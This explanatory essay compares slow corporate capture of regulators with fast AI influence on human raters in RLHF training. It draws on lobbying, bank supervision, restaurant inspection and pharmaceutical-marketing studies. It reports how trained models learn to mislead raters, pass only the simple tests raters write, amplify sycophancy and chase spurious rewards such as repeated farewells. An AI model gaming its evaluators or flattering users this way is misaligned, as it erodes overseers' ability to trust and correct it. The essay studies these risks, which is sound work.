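# Speed and frequency of AI influence on human raters compared with slow corporate lobbying

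## What is being compared, and why does speed matter?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Scholars have studied it since at least the 1950s, in railways, airlines, banking and other industries. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models in which people judge a model's outputs and the training steers it towards outputs that people are likely to approve. In both cases, someone has the job of correcting a powerful party that gains whenever it wins approval it has not earned.

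An industry usually needs years of lobbying to win over a government agency, while a rater, a person whose judgment of a model's output helps train or test the model, may give a verdict within minutes. People disagree about whether this difference in speed makes AI influence more dangerous than corporate influence or easier to catch.

### How industries win over their regulators

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly serves their interests. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, and an industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fix prices. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any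 new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In return, the industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions.

Stigler also explained why voters put up with this. A traveller can choose the train over the plane on every trip, but a voter can act only at elections, and on many policies at once. Each voter also loses so little from any single favour to an industry that learning about it is not worth the effort. In his theory, industries therefore keep their favours partly because the public so rarely corrects its representatives.

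Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and they think some of his language exaggerates the power of business. Within about a decade of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that regulation protects established firms. They also question his evidence. Stigler found that states with short railway hauls, where trucks competed most with trains, set tighter weight limits on trucks, and he took this as a sign of railway influence. But states with long hauls may have been less densely populated, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there. Capture and honest regulation explain the same rule equally well, which makes it hard to detect capture from its results.

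A more recent definition deals with this by requiring two things. For Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, capture consists of a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that results from industry influence on policymakers. They sort the direct routes into four groups:

- Personal engagement covers taking part in policymaking and obstructing its procedures. Lobbying, meaning organised attempts by firms or groups to influence officials' decisions, belongs here. It is one route to capture among several.
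- Incentive shaping covers donations, gifts and the "revolving door", the movement of staff between agencies and the firms they oversee, which gives officials a career reason to please the industry.
- Information capture covers control over which questions reach the agenda and which facts reach officials, or burying officials in more material than they can use.
- Cultural capture arises when officials and firms share a background, a social circle or a sense of who deserves respect, and so share assumptions.

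Industry can also influence policy indirectly, through academics, think tanks, the media or the general public. When Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of 17 interviews and advocacy in 13, but most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at that time. Influence that leads to good policy is not capture, and industry often knows things that regulators need to know.

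The older theory of capture, as James Kwak observes in ProMarket, concentrated on financial means such as bribes, revolving doors and donations. A language model in training has no money or jobs to offer a rater. Its influence is closer to information capture, because it chooses the answer, the supporting evidence and the tone, and the rater often has little time to consult other sources. This influence does no harm when the model persuades a rater of something true.

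### How human approval trains a model

RLHF has three steps, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers first collect human judgments of outputs, often by showing a rater two outputs and asking which is better. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. On ChatbotArena, for instance, users enter their own prompts and choose between two models' outputs. The developers then train a reward model, a program that learns from these judgments to score new outputs in the raters' place. Finally, they train the language model against the reward model. In each round, called an episode, the language model produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use a reward model because asking a person in every episode would cost too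 much, so a language model can go through many episodes without any human contact.

Problems arise when three measures disagree: whether the output is correct, whether a rater who is usually short of time judges it correct, and the reward model's score, which imitates the rater's judgment and shares its weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how this can happen. Their raters checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave the model full reward in training if its program passed the two simplest tests available. A correct program had to pass all the tests, 34 on average, so an incorrect program could still earn full reward.

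A reward model of this kind measures approval instead of truth, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that models can exploit the difference. If raters prefer confident or long answers, training will favour confidence and length. If they prefer answers that agree with them, it will favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone, because training reinforces whatever produces outputs that win approval.

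Finding such errors requires a trusted label, which is a verdict independent of the rater and the model, for example from an expert with ample time. Researchers can use trusted labels to compute the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. If an expert finds 100 wrong answers in a batch and the raters had accepted 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

A high false positive rate does not show that the raters have changed. A misjudgment is a wrong verdict on one output and need not affect the next, whereas rater drift is a change in how a rater judges that persists across interactions. A captured official resembles a rater who has drifted. In RLHF, however, the model can change a great deal while the raters stay the same, because training exploits errors they were already prone to make.

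### The dispute

An optimistic view is that an imperfect target does little harm as long as people keep correcting it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them, and all the features draw on limited resources. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best feed puts 5 into each, for a total of 20. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall no lower than zero, it puts about 7.1 into each of the first two and nothing into the rest, and the total drops to about 14.1.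 If the neglected features can fall far enough, the loss under a fixed target has no limit.

The losses need not come at the start. In a simulation of the same example, value first rises, then levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who regularly revises the target based on the current state can gain overall, even under adversarial assumptions. This is the formal case for tolerating imperfect targets, and it depends on speed because a revision has to arrive before the damage outweighs the gains.

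It also depends on the person judging well. The robot in this model acts on the world without changing the person's preferences, but firms do try to influence their regulators, and a trained model might influence its raters too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that RLHF will reward misleading behaviour wherever people can be tricked into giving positive feedback. Correction can also fail when the overseer mistakes a model's agreement for accuracy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may learn to treat a human challenge as a sign that its answer was wrong, and then give way to a person who is mistaken.

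Several writers have compared this to the corruption of institutions. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) likens the incentives of RLHF to those at the court of the late Qin dynasty in China, with the reward model in the place of the sovereign's will. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) uses the term "regulatory capture" for a different process, in which a reinforcement learning system comes to dominate a field such as transport or welfare, its sensors become the main source of information there, and independent agencies start to reshape the field to suit the system. That process affects whole agencies, whereas a rater's wrong verdict involves one person and one output.

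Societies survive capture, which might be reassuring if AI influence resembles it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a broader version of this point. The usual argument for catastrophe is that highly capable, goal-directed AI systems with bad goals would take control of the future. Much the same argument applies to corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from the public's, yet people keep the resulting problems more or less under control. AI Impacts allows that there may be a relevant difference, such as that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat. But then anyone who argues that AI would be catastrophic has to name the difference and base the argument on it.

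Speed is one obvious way AI influence on raters may differ from corporate lobbying. *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that no number of people working together will ever program an operating system in one minute. That point is about how fast a system works, but influence also depends on the rater, who still needs minutes to read an argument that a model may write in seconds. An objection based on speed therefore has to compare the time the whole loop takes, from output to verdict to changed model, with the time people need to notice a problem and fix it.

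The speed of that loop supports two opposite conclusions. The pessimistic one is that influence happens faster than correction. By the time anyone reviews the verdicts, the model has already learned from them, and if the reviewers rely on the same raters, the review will repeat their errors. Paul Christiano (2019), in the discussion of his essay *What failure looks like*, expected that the last period in which people could still change course might look brief to an onlooker. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman doubted that a halfway state would last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to undo harms such as manipulation by click-maximising algorithms, and people who had lost the power to undo such harms to go on to lose nearly all control.

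Fast influence may leave frequent evidence, because each contact can put an output and a verdict on file. An agency makes comparatively few major decisions, each in its own circumstances, and a single decision may fit several explanations, as the truck limits show. Thousands of similar verdicts are easier to compare, and a bias too small to see in ten of them may be plain in ten thousand. But more records help only if at least a sample has trusted labels, because otherwise a rater's approval of a wrong answer looks the same as approval of a right one.

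### What "faster" can mean

The claim that AI influence is faster than lobbying can mean several things, which don't always go together. Time per contact is how long one interaction lasts. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, human judges spent at most three minutes on a question about a text and ten on a program. The number of contacts is how often a human judge and the influencing party interact, which in RLHF is not the same as the number of episodes. The effect per contact is how far one interaction moves a judgment, and persistence is how much of that movement remains later.

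We can't infer much about total influence from the number of contacts without knowing how much of the influence persists between them. For example, suppose each contact moves a rater by one unit, and a fixed share *p* of the accumulated shift survives until the next contact. The shift after *n* contacts is then 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹.

| Share surviving between contacts | Shift after 10 contacts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
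|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If each contact shifts a rater by one unit and none of that shift lasts until the next contact, a thousand contacts leave the rater no more changed than one. If 90% of the shift carries over each time, the total levels off at ten units, which is less than a lobbyist achieves by moving an official twenty units through a single lasting relationship. Real effects will not be this regular, and shorter gaps between contacts would probably leave less time for a shift to fade.

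The table covers only the rater, but influence can also persist in the model. Once training has reinforced a persuasive habit, the model uses it with every new rater. Replacing the raters would remove any drift among them but leave the habit in place.

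## How long does it take an industry to sway its regulator?

The belief that capture takes a long time comes largely from the political scientist Marver Bernstein. His *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described four stages in the life of an agency. During gestation, organised groups press for a law against some abuse and usually win one that defines the agency's tasks vaguely. In youth, the agency has a crusading spirit and tries new methods while the public is still watching. In maturity, it settles into standard procedures, the public loses interest, and the agency struggles to keep its budget without the industry's help. In old age, it maintains the status quo and falls behind with its work, until a new law directs it to tackle a newly discovered abuse and the cycle starts again.

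Bernstein set no length for old age, and rival theories imply quite different speeds of capture. Stigler argued that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, in which case an agency can serve its industry from the day it opens. In Weingast's (1978) model, politicians look after the wider public while an issue affects how people vote, and producers dominate the agency once it no longer does. A captured agency can recover when the public takes up the issue again. The speed of capture in this model depends on how long voters pay attention, and hardly at all on the agency's age.

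### Years to change a policy

Lobbying campaigns are easier to time than the ageing of an agency. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and government officials about 98 issues. They drew the issues at random from whatever lobbyists in Washington were working on between 1999 and 2002, so the sample included obscure questions about reimbursement rates as well as trade with China. They followed each issue for about four years.

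| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Most of the campaigns also lasted longer than the interview period. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues began before the first two-year cycle and continued after it. Lobbying on only six issues began and ended within those two years.

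These figures suggest that lobbying is slow, but not that it is weak. The most common goal among the people Baumgartner and colleagues studied was to keep a policy as it was, so inaction was often a success for someone. Existing policies also reflect earlier lobbying. At the time of the study, for example, American students borrowed from banks that charged a fee while the government guaranteed repayment, and the banks had defended this arrangement in one Congress after another. An industry that already has the policy it wants can wait. Of the 40 policy changes that did occur, 27 were significant.

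The study also covers much more than corporate pressure, since about 40% of the advocates were government officials and many others came from unions and citizen groups. Business won nine of the eleven issues on which it faced organised labour, but only nine of sixteen against coalitions that included citizen groups. Greater resources helped the side seeking change during the first two years but made no significant difference after four years. The sample leans towards issues that involved Congress, so it may miss quieter disputes inside agencies, where capture in the strict sense would occur.

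A more important limitation for a comparison with raters is that a policy can take much longer to change than an official's mind. A lobbyist might persuade a committee chair over one lunch, then wait four years for enough votes to change the policy.

### How long an examiner may stay with one bank

A bank examiner may deal with the same bank for years. Regulators limit that time, and the limits are a rough guide to how long they think an examiner can safely stay with one bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, collected some of these limits in *Bank Supervision* (2020). At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises most American banks, the examiner in charge of a large bank may serve for at most five years. The examiner in charge of a small bank may lead at most two consecutive examinations,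 which come every 12 to 18 months, so the limit is roughly two or three years.

An FDIC case manager coordinates communication with a bank and reviews the examiners' reports. The other two federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), rotate staff in comparable roles every five years. The FDIC has no such requirement for its case managers at large banks, and GAO's *Bank Supervision* (November 2024) criticised the agency for this.

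The agencies chose two to five years by judgment, not by measuring when examiners begin to yield to the banks. Rotation also removes examiners who know the bank, so a five-year limit is probably a compromise between independence and expertise. It is also unclear from the rules whether the danger comes from time or from the number of contacts. An examiner may deal with a large bank continuously for five years but has to leave a small bank after two examinations.

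GAO based part of its 2024 findings on interviews with 109 examiners at the three regulators. Examiners at two institutions described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal and possibly inappropriate meetings with the bank. FDIC examiners also described managers who changed or deleted substantial findings without asking them. One examiner in charge learned that findings were missing only when the final report was going to the bank and the examiner saw it.

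This testimony is serious, but it can't show how common the problem is or how quickly it develops. GAO sought out at least one institution that had failed and others where problems had stayed open a long time, and it warns that the interviews do not represent examiners in general. Some complaints may describe ordinary disagreements between staff and managers. GAO did not test whether bias increased with the years a case manager had spent on one bank.

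The FDIC rejected the advice to rotate case managers. According to GAO, the agency regards them as a separate defence against capture, and in 2019 it had counted their reviews among its protections. That view is compatible with the advice, because a case manager who can catch an examiner who has grown too friendly with a bank can also grow too friendly with it.

Some influence may not depend on friendship. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) studied American banks that alternate between a state and a federal supervisor at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. The banks don't choose the timing, so the researchers could compare how two supervisors judged the same bank under the same rules. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Under federal supervision, banks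 reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital, and some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due.

One possible reason is that these banks pay examination fees to their state supervisor but not to the federal one, so a strict state risks losing a bank, and its fees, to a more lenient supervisor elsewhere. Larger banks pay more, and the gap between state and federal ratings grew with bank size, as this explanation predicts. But Agarwal and colleagues describe their evidence on causes as "far from conclusive", and they also found that differences between the supervisors' staffs explained part of the variation. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, although that alone doesn't show that leniency caused them.

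If fees are the reason for this influence, it needs no time to develop. A newly hired state examiner joins an agency that already depends on the fees, and moving examiners from bank to bank doesn't change that. Alternating examinations between state and federal agencies reveals the difference in leniency, because both assess the same bank. The FDIC lists this alternation as one of its safeguards against capture. A second set of examiners may well notice things the first set missed, but state supervisors, whom Agarwal and colleagues found more lenient, still conduct every other examination.

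### What changes after the first inspection

Restaurant inspections are shorter and far more numerous, so they show more clearly what happens from one contact to the next. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) analysed 426,831 regular inspections of 60,976 restaurants in Florida between 2004 and 2010. The inspections were unannounced and, on average, about six months apart. An inspector visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than an inspector who had been there before.

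Nearly all of the decline came between an inspector's first and second visits. For a typical sequence of visits, the researchers' model predicts that the inspector will report 0.29 fewer critical violations on the second visit than on the first, or about 18% of the average number. Between the second and third visits, the predicted decline is only 0.013, or less than 1%. When a new inspector takes over, the count jumps up again and the pattern repeats.

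Jin and Lee rule out the possibility that these numbers show restaurants capturing their inspectors within a single visit. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount, so a restaurant had little to gain from winning over an inspector. An owner willing to offer a bribe would also have reason to do it on the first visit, before the inspector had written a long report. The gap can't be explained by the agency sending new inspectors to dirty restaurants either. Assignments depended largely on where inspectors lived and on when others retired or joined, and the gap remained when Jin and Lee allowed for this.

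Jin and Lee offer two other explanations. The first is that a returning inspector tends to concentrate on the places that had problems last time, while a newcomer has to check everything. The second is that restaurants adapt to the inspector they expect. Inspectors differ widely in how strict they are and in what they care about, so a restaurant that expects the same person back will work on whatever that person criticised. An inspector who cares about bathrooms will find clean bathrooms next time, while food may still be sitting at the wrong temperature. After allowing for differences between inspectors, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector still reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, which they attribute mainly to the new inspector's greater attention.

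The case against bribery as the explanation is convincing, but a milder kind of influence is harder to rule out. Inspectors may go easy on people they have met, even with no financial reason to. GAO's list of ways to capture a regulator includes making confrontation so unpleasant that examiners soften their findings to avoid it. Such reluctance would also reduce reported violations after the first visit, just as fading attention would, and Jin and Lee leave open why attention fades. A reliable record of the violations present at each visit would show how much of the decline came from cleaner restaurants and how much from inspectors missing or ignoring them.

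Private auditors show a similar pattern. Jin and Lee cite a study by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) of audits that check whether factories in global supply chains follow labour codes of conduct. Auditors reported more violations at factories they had not audited before. These auditors worked in teams for private firms, so the effect does not seem limited to government inspectors working alone.

One of the two mechanisms behind the Florida result resembles what happens in RLHF. A restaurant can clean whatever its inspector checks, much as Wen and colleagues' model could earn full reward by passing the simple tests a human checker was likely to write. The evaluator's standard doesn't have to change in either case. The restaurant can learn what to work on from a single inspection report.

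### Influence in a single meeting

The best-known evidence that one contact can influence a professional comes from medicine. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) compared American doctors who had received meals from drug companies with those who had not. According to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals*, the sample covered 279,669 doctors and 63,524 payments made between August and December 2013. Each meal promoted one of four brand-name drugs that had competitors in the same class.

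Doctors who had received a single meal were more likely to choose the promoted drug over its competitors than doctors who had received none. The difference is given as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of choosing the drug in the two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. After one meal the ratios were 1.18 for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 for the blood-pressure drug olmesartan, 1.70 for nebivolol, another blood-pressure drug, and 2.18 for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. These ratios can sound larger than the change in prescribing. Desvenlafaxine made up about 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, and a doctor who started at that level would, with 2.18 times the odds, prescribe it about 1.3% of the time.

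DeJong and colleagues report an association between meals and prescriptions and do not claim that the meals caused the prescriptions. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* notes that companies may choose to give gifts to doctors who already prescribe expensive drugs. Doctors who accept free meals may also differ from those who refuse them. Doctors who received more meals did prescribe more of the drug, but this doesn't settle the question of cause, since a company has good reason to invite its heaviest prescribers again.

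*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* matched 102,590 doctors so that those who had received payments in 2016 resembled those who had not. In 2017 the paid doctors had about 58 more insulin claims each, but the change in claims since 2016 was only 2.4 higher for the paid doctors. Most of the gap therefore already existed in the year of the payments. The 2.4 figure may be too low, because payments made early in 2016 or in previous years could already have raised the 2016 claims. Even so, attributing all 58 claims to the 2016 payments would greatly overstate their effect.

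Evidence about the order of events is more useful for measuring speed. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a review, includes a 2009 study by Søndergaard of drug company representatives' visits to general practitioners. The first visit shifted the doctors' choices towards the promoted asthma drug, with an odds ratio of 2.39. The study comes closer to supporting a claim about fast influence because it looks at what followed the first contact.

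*Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* reports no significant link between attending industry-paid lunches or dinners and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug. The same review also describes doctors who prescribed two of a company's drugs about three times as often after attending its all-expenses-paid symposium, though they insisted that the trip had made no difference to them.

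Doctors are relevant here because, like regulators, they exercise professional judgment on behalf of someone else, while a company with a stake in the result gives them information and hospitality. A single meeting can plausibly influence such a person, and the first-visit study supports this better than the evidence on meals does. The evidence does not suggest that one lunch could make a doctor reliably serve the company's interests. The measured shifts are in the choice between similar drugs, where a doctor may have no strong preference to begin with, and a prescription for the brand-name drug may be the right one.

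### How long correction takes

Whether slow influence is safer depends on how quickly anyone corrects it. In banking, correction can also take years, even after the regulator has noticed the problem. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024), supervisors had identified many concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018. They took no enforcement action that would have forced the banks to fix the problems, and both banks failed in March 2023. Between 2019 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% for 19 similar banks.

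Slow enforcement can have causes other than capture. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a warning to an enforcement action were often unclear and lacked measurable criteria. The law requires increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls, but capital often falls only after other signs of trouble have appeared. Supervisors with such vague instructions would have been slow to act even if they were honest. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that the banks had influenced the decisions.

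Bank supervision is slow even when nothing goes wrong. If a small bank on an 18-month schedule develops a problem just after an examination, examiners will first see it at the next one, and the FDIC typically takes about two months from the start of an examination to send its report. Under a policy the FDIC adopted in August 2023, examiners must consider stronger action if the bank has still not fixed the problem by the following examination, three years after it began. Larger banks are supervised continuously, which should shorten the wait, but it did not for Silicon Valley Bank or Signature.

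Correcting regulators can take longer still. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to write rules for intervening early in troubled institutions by January 2012. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule that year but never completed it. According to GAO, its reasons were that other rules already covered much of the same material and that automatic triggers could have harmful side effects. For example, a bank might refuse to use its reserves in a crisis for fear of a penalty. These may be good reasons, but parts of what Congress ordered were still missing more than twelve years after the deadline.

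GAO's recommendations show how much an agency's response time depends on whether it agrees. In November 2024, GAO advised the FDIC to keep a central record of the agency's recommendations to banks, and after hearing from the FDIC in August 2025, GAO accepted that it had done so. The FDIC opposed GAO's advice to rotate case managers, and that recommendation was still open in June 2026, when GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) raised it again with the agency's chairman. The Federal Reserve was still reviewing its enforcement procedures in August 2026, more than two years after GAO had told it to make them clearer. GAO looks back five years to measure how many of its recommendations agencies have implemented, and the rate was 77% across the government and 80% at the FDIC.

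Missing records add to the delay. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC deleted some documents after one examination cycle, which made it harder to investigate an examiner's earlier decisions. The FDIC also had a policy of reviewing the work of examiners who left to join a bank they had recently examined, but it did not systematically ask departing examiners where they were going.

### Slow policies and quick contacts

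Corporate influence on policies and institutions is slow. Changing a law or a rule often takes more than four years, and because defenders of the status quo usually win, an industry that succeeds may keep the result for much longer. Personal ties between examiners and banks probably also take years to become dangerous, although the evidence is mostly the agencies' own rotation rules. But an agency that depends on an industry for its income is under pressure from the start.

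A company can sway a single judgment quickly. One visit from a sales representative can shift a doctor's choice of drug, and one inspection is enough to show a restaurant what its inspector looks for. In Florida, the six months between an inspector's first and second visits were mostly waiting time. If the same inspector had come back the next day, the restaurant would have had less time to clean, but the inspector would already have known where to look and might have checked less of the rest. Corporate influence is therefore slow partly because officials and firms seldom meet, and a party that could arrange more frequent contact would avoid that part of the delay. It would still have to wait for votes, budgets and new rules to change a policy, but a model can get a rater's approval for one answer without any of these.

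## How often does a model in training meet a human judgment?

In many RLHF training runs, no rater sees the output of any episode, so these runs don't resemble high-speed lobbying in which the model tries out an argument on a rater in every episode. How often raters see the model's output depends on which of three main arrangements the developers use to collect human judgments.

| Arrangement | Who judges | When | Can the output being trained reach a person? |
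|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | Raters, and then a reward model in their place | Raters finish before training starts | No |
| Repeated rounds with fresh labels | Raters who compare outputs from recent versions of the model | Between rounds of training | Some outputs can |
| Direct training on user reactions | Users, by accepting or rejecting what they see | During ordinary use, shortly before the next update | Yes, unless the model shows the user nothing |

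### A fixed reward model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers used the first arrangement to train an openly available model. In each iteration of the RLHF stage, the model wrote five answers to each of 768 prompts, and a reward model scored them. The researchers released the version from iteration 29, after about 111,000 scored answers. They collected no new human judgments for any part of the training. At three minutes per answer, the limit Wen and colleagues set for a question about a text, a person would have needed about 5,600 hours to judge them all, or nearly three years of full-time work.

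The reward model came from another company, Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained it on 26 million pairs of answers. People checked labels only in the first stage, which produced about one million pairs, and language models labelled some of those. In the second stage, language models and an earlier reward model did all the checking. So at most about 4% of the pairs have labels that came directly from people. Those people can't have seen the answers the reward model later scored, because they gave their judgments before it was trained.

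Those people worked under better conditions than Wen and colleagues' judges, so a stored judgment isn't necessarily careless. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they could consult other AI models as long as they made the final decision themselves.

An AI judge also measured the result of Amazon's RLHF stage, and preferred the model's creative writing to a reference model's 53% of the time, up from 39% before. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last in their training to reduce the time the model spent training against a learned reward, which is especially easy to exploit.

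### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers usually keep updating their preference data and reward models, which makes RLHF an ongoing process. Raters therefore do see the model's outputs, but only a sample of them.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several schedules for collecting verdicts and training on them. In one, the researchers collect 25,600 verdicts, train the reward model and the language model, and then use the updated language model to write the answers for the next 25,600. Each round starts again from the original model and uses every verdict so far, so early misjudgments stay in the data, although later verdicts can outweigh them.

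Another schedule updates the model after every 64 judgments. For each update, the model writes sixteen answers to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 answers. The rater compares two answers to each of 64 prompts, and so sees 128 answers. The update uses about 512 answers, which the algorithm picks largely by their reward scores. Even though the updates are nearly continuous, the rater never sees about three-quarters of the answers that change the model.

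The most efficient method in the study needed fewer than 20,000 verdicts to match what a fixed reward model achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured success by how often the rater preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The method therefore gained more than ten times as much approval per verdict, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Each mistaken verdict would presumably also have more influence on the model. The "rater" in these experiments was itself a large reward model trained on real human feedback, so the results don't show how people would have responded.

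New labels can reduce an error or entrench it. Suppose a model has learned to sound confident when it is wrong. If raters notice this in the next round, their labels will lower the score for such answers, but if the confidence misleads them again, the reward model will be trained on more examples in which raters preferred the wrong answer.

### Direct training on user reactions

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, comes closest to having a human judgment in every episode. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing, in which case there is no human judgment. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward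 for showing it is *p* − 0.25, so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Cursor also trains a larger programming model, Composer, on users' responses. It can release a new version of Composer every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, and users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of Cursor write that most other providers still train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release new models every few months.

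Training on user reactions can also follow the first arrangement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million chatbot responses, 100,000 of which users had marked with a heart. They then trained a language model against this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety. A run would have produced roughly five million answers in one or two days, based on about 10,000 steps, 128 prompts per step and four answers per prompt. Users saw only the finished models, in a later test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a small test on users once a candidate model was ready.

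### More episodes than verdicts

Early RLHF used similar numbers of prompts to collect human judgments and to train the model. OpenAI's InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 to train the language model against it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Recent projects can train on far more prompts without asking anyone to judge the answers. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a set of 1.25 million RLHF prompts built without human annotators.

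Small projects can also run through episodes quickly. The training runs in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) lasted about 30,000 episodes on one dataset and 70,000 on another, and each took 24 to 48 hours on four graphics processors. That is one episode every few seconds, hardly enough time for a person to read an answer. These counts are only roughly comparable with the others because some projects count prompts and others count answers, and a model may write several answers to one prompt.

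The number of training episodes is a poor measure of influence because more training doesn't always increase approval. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers added five million new prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. About 90% of the new prompts already scored above 0.5 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, which left less room for improvement.

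### Selection without intention

Meta's experiment shows how training can exploit people's habits without any intention on the model's part. In the company's data, messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The hearts may have been sincere, but the reward model learned to associate them with farewells. The model that Han and colleagues trained most strongly on hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, compared with 0.7% for the model trained without them. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not tried to leave.

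Raters' preferences for agreeable answers can work in the same way. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) found that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of its preference data, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. If these disagreements are random, they will largely cancel out over many labels, but the reward model will learn a preference that most raters share, along with everything else they like.

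### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated how far such a bias can shift a model. In their analysis, training seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result keeps the starting model's range of answers to a prompt, multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It follows that

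E_β[*g*] − E₀[*g*] = Cov₀(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *g* marks the undesirable behaviour. Here it is 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief.
- E₀[*g*] is the average of *g* under the starting model, which is its rate of agreement with the false belief. E_β[*g*] is the rate after training.
- *r* is the reward model's score for an answer.
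- β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes reward count for more and the penalty for less.
- Cov₀ is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive if *g* and e^(β*r*) tend to be high together.
- *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the starting model's answers, and it does the rescaling.

Agreement with false beliefs therefore increases if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(β*r*) than its other answers. Once the developers have chosen β, the formula depends only on the starting model and the reward model, which both exist before training begins.

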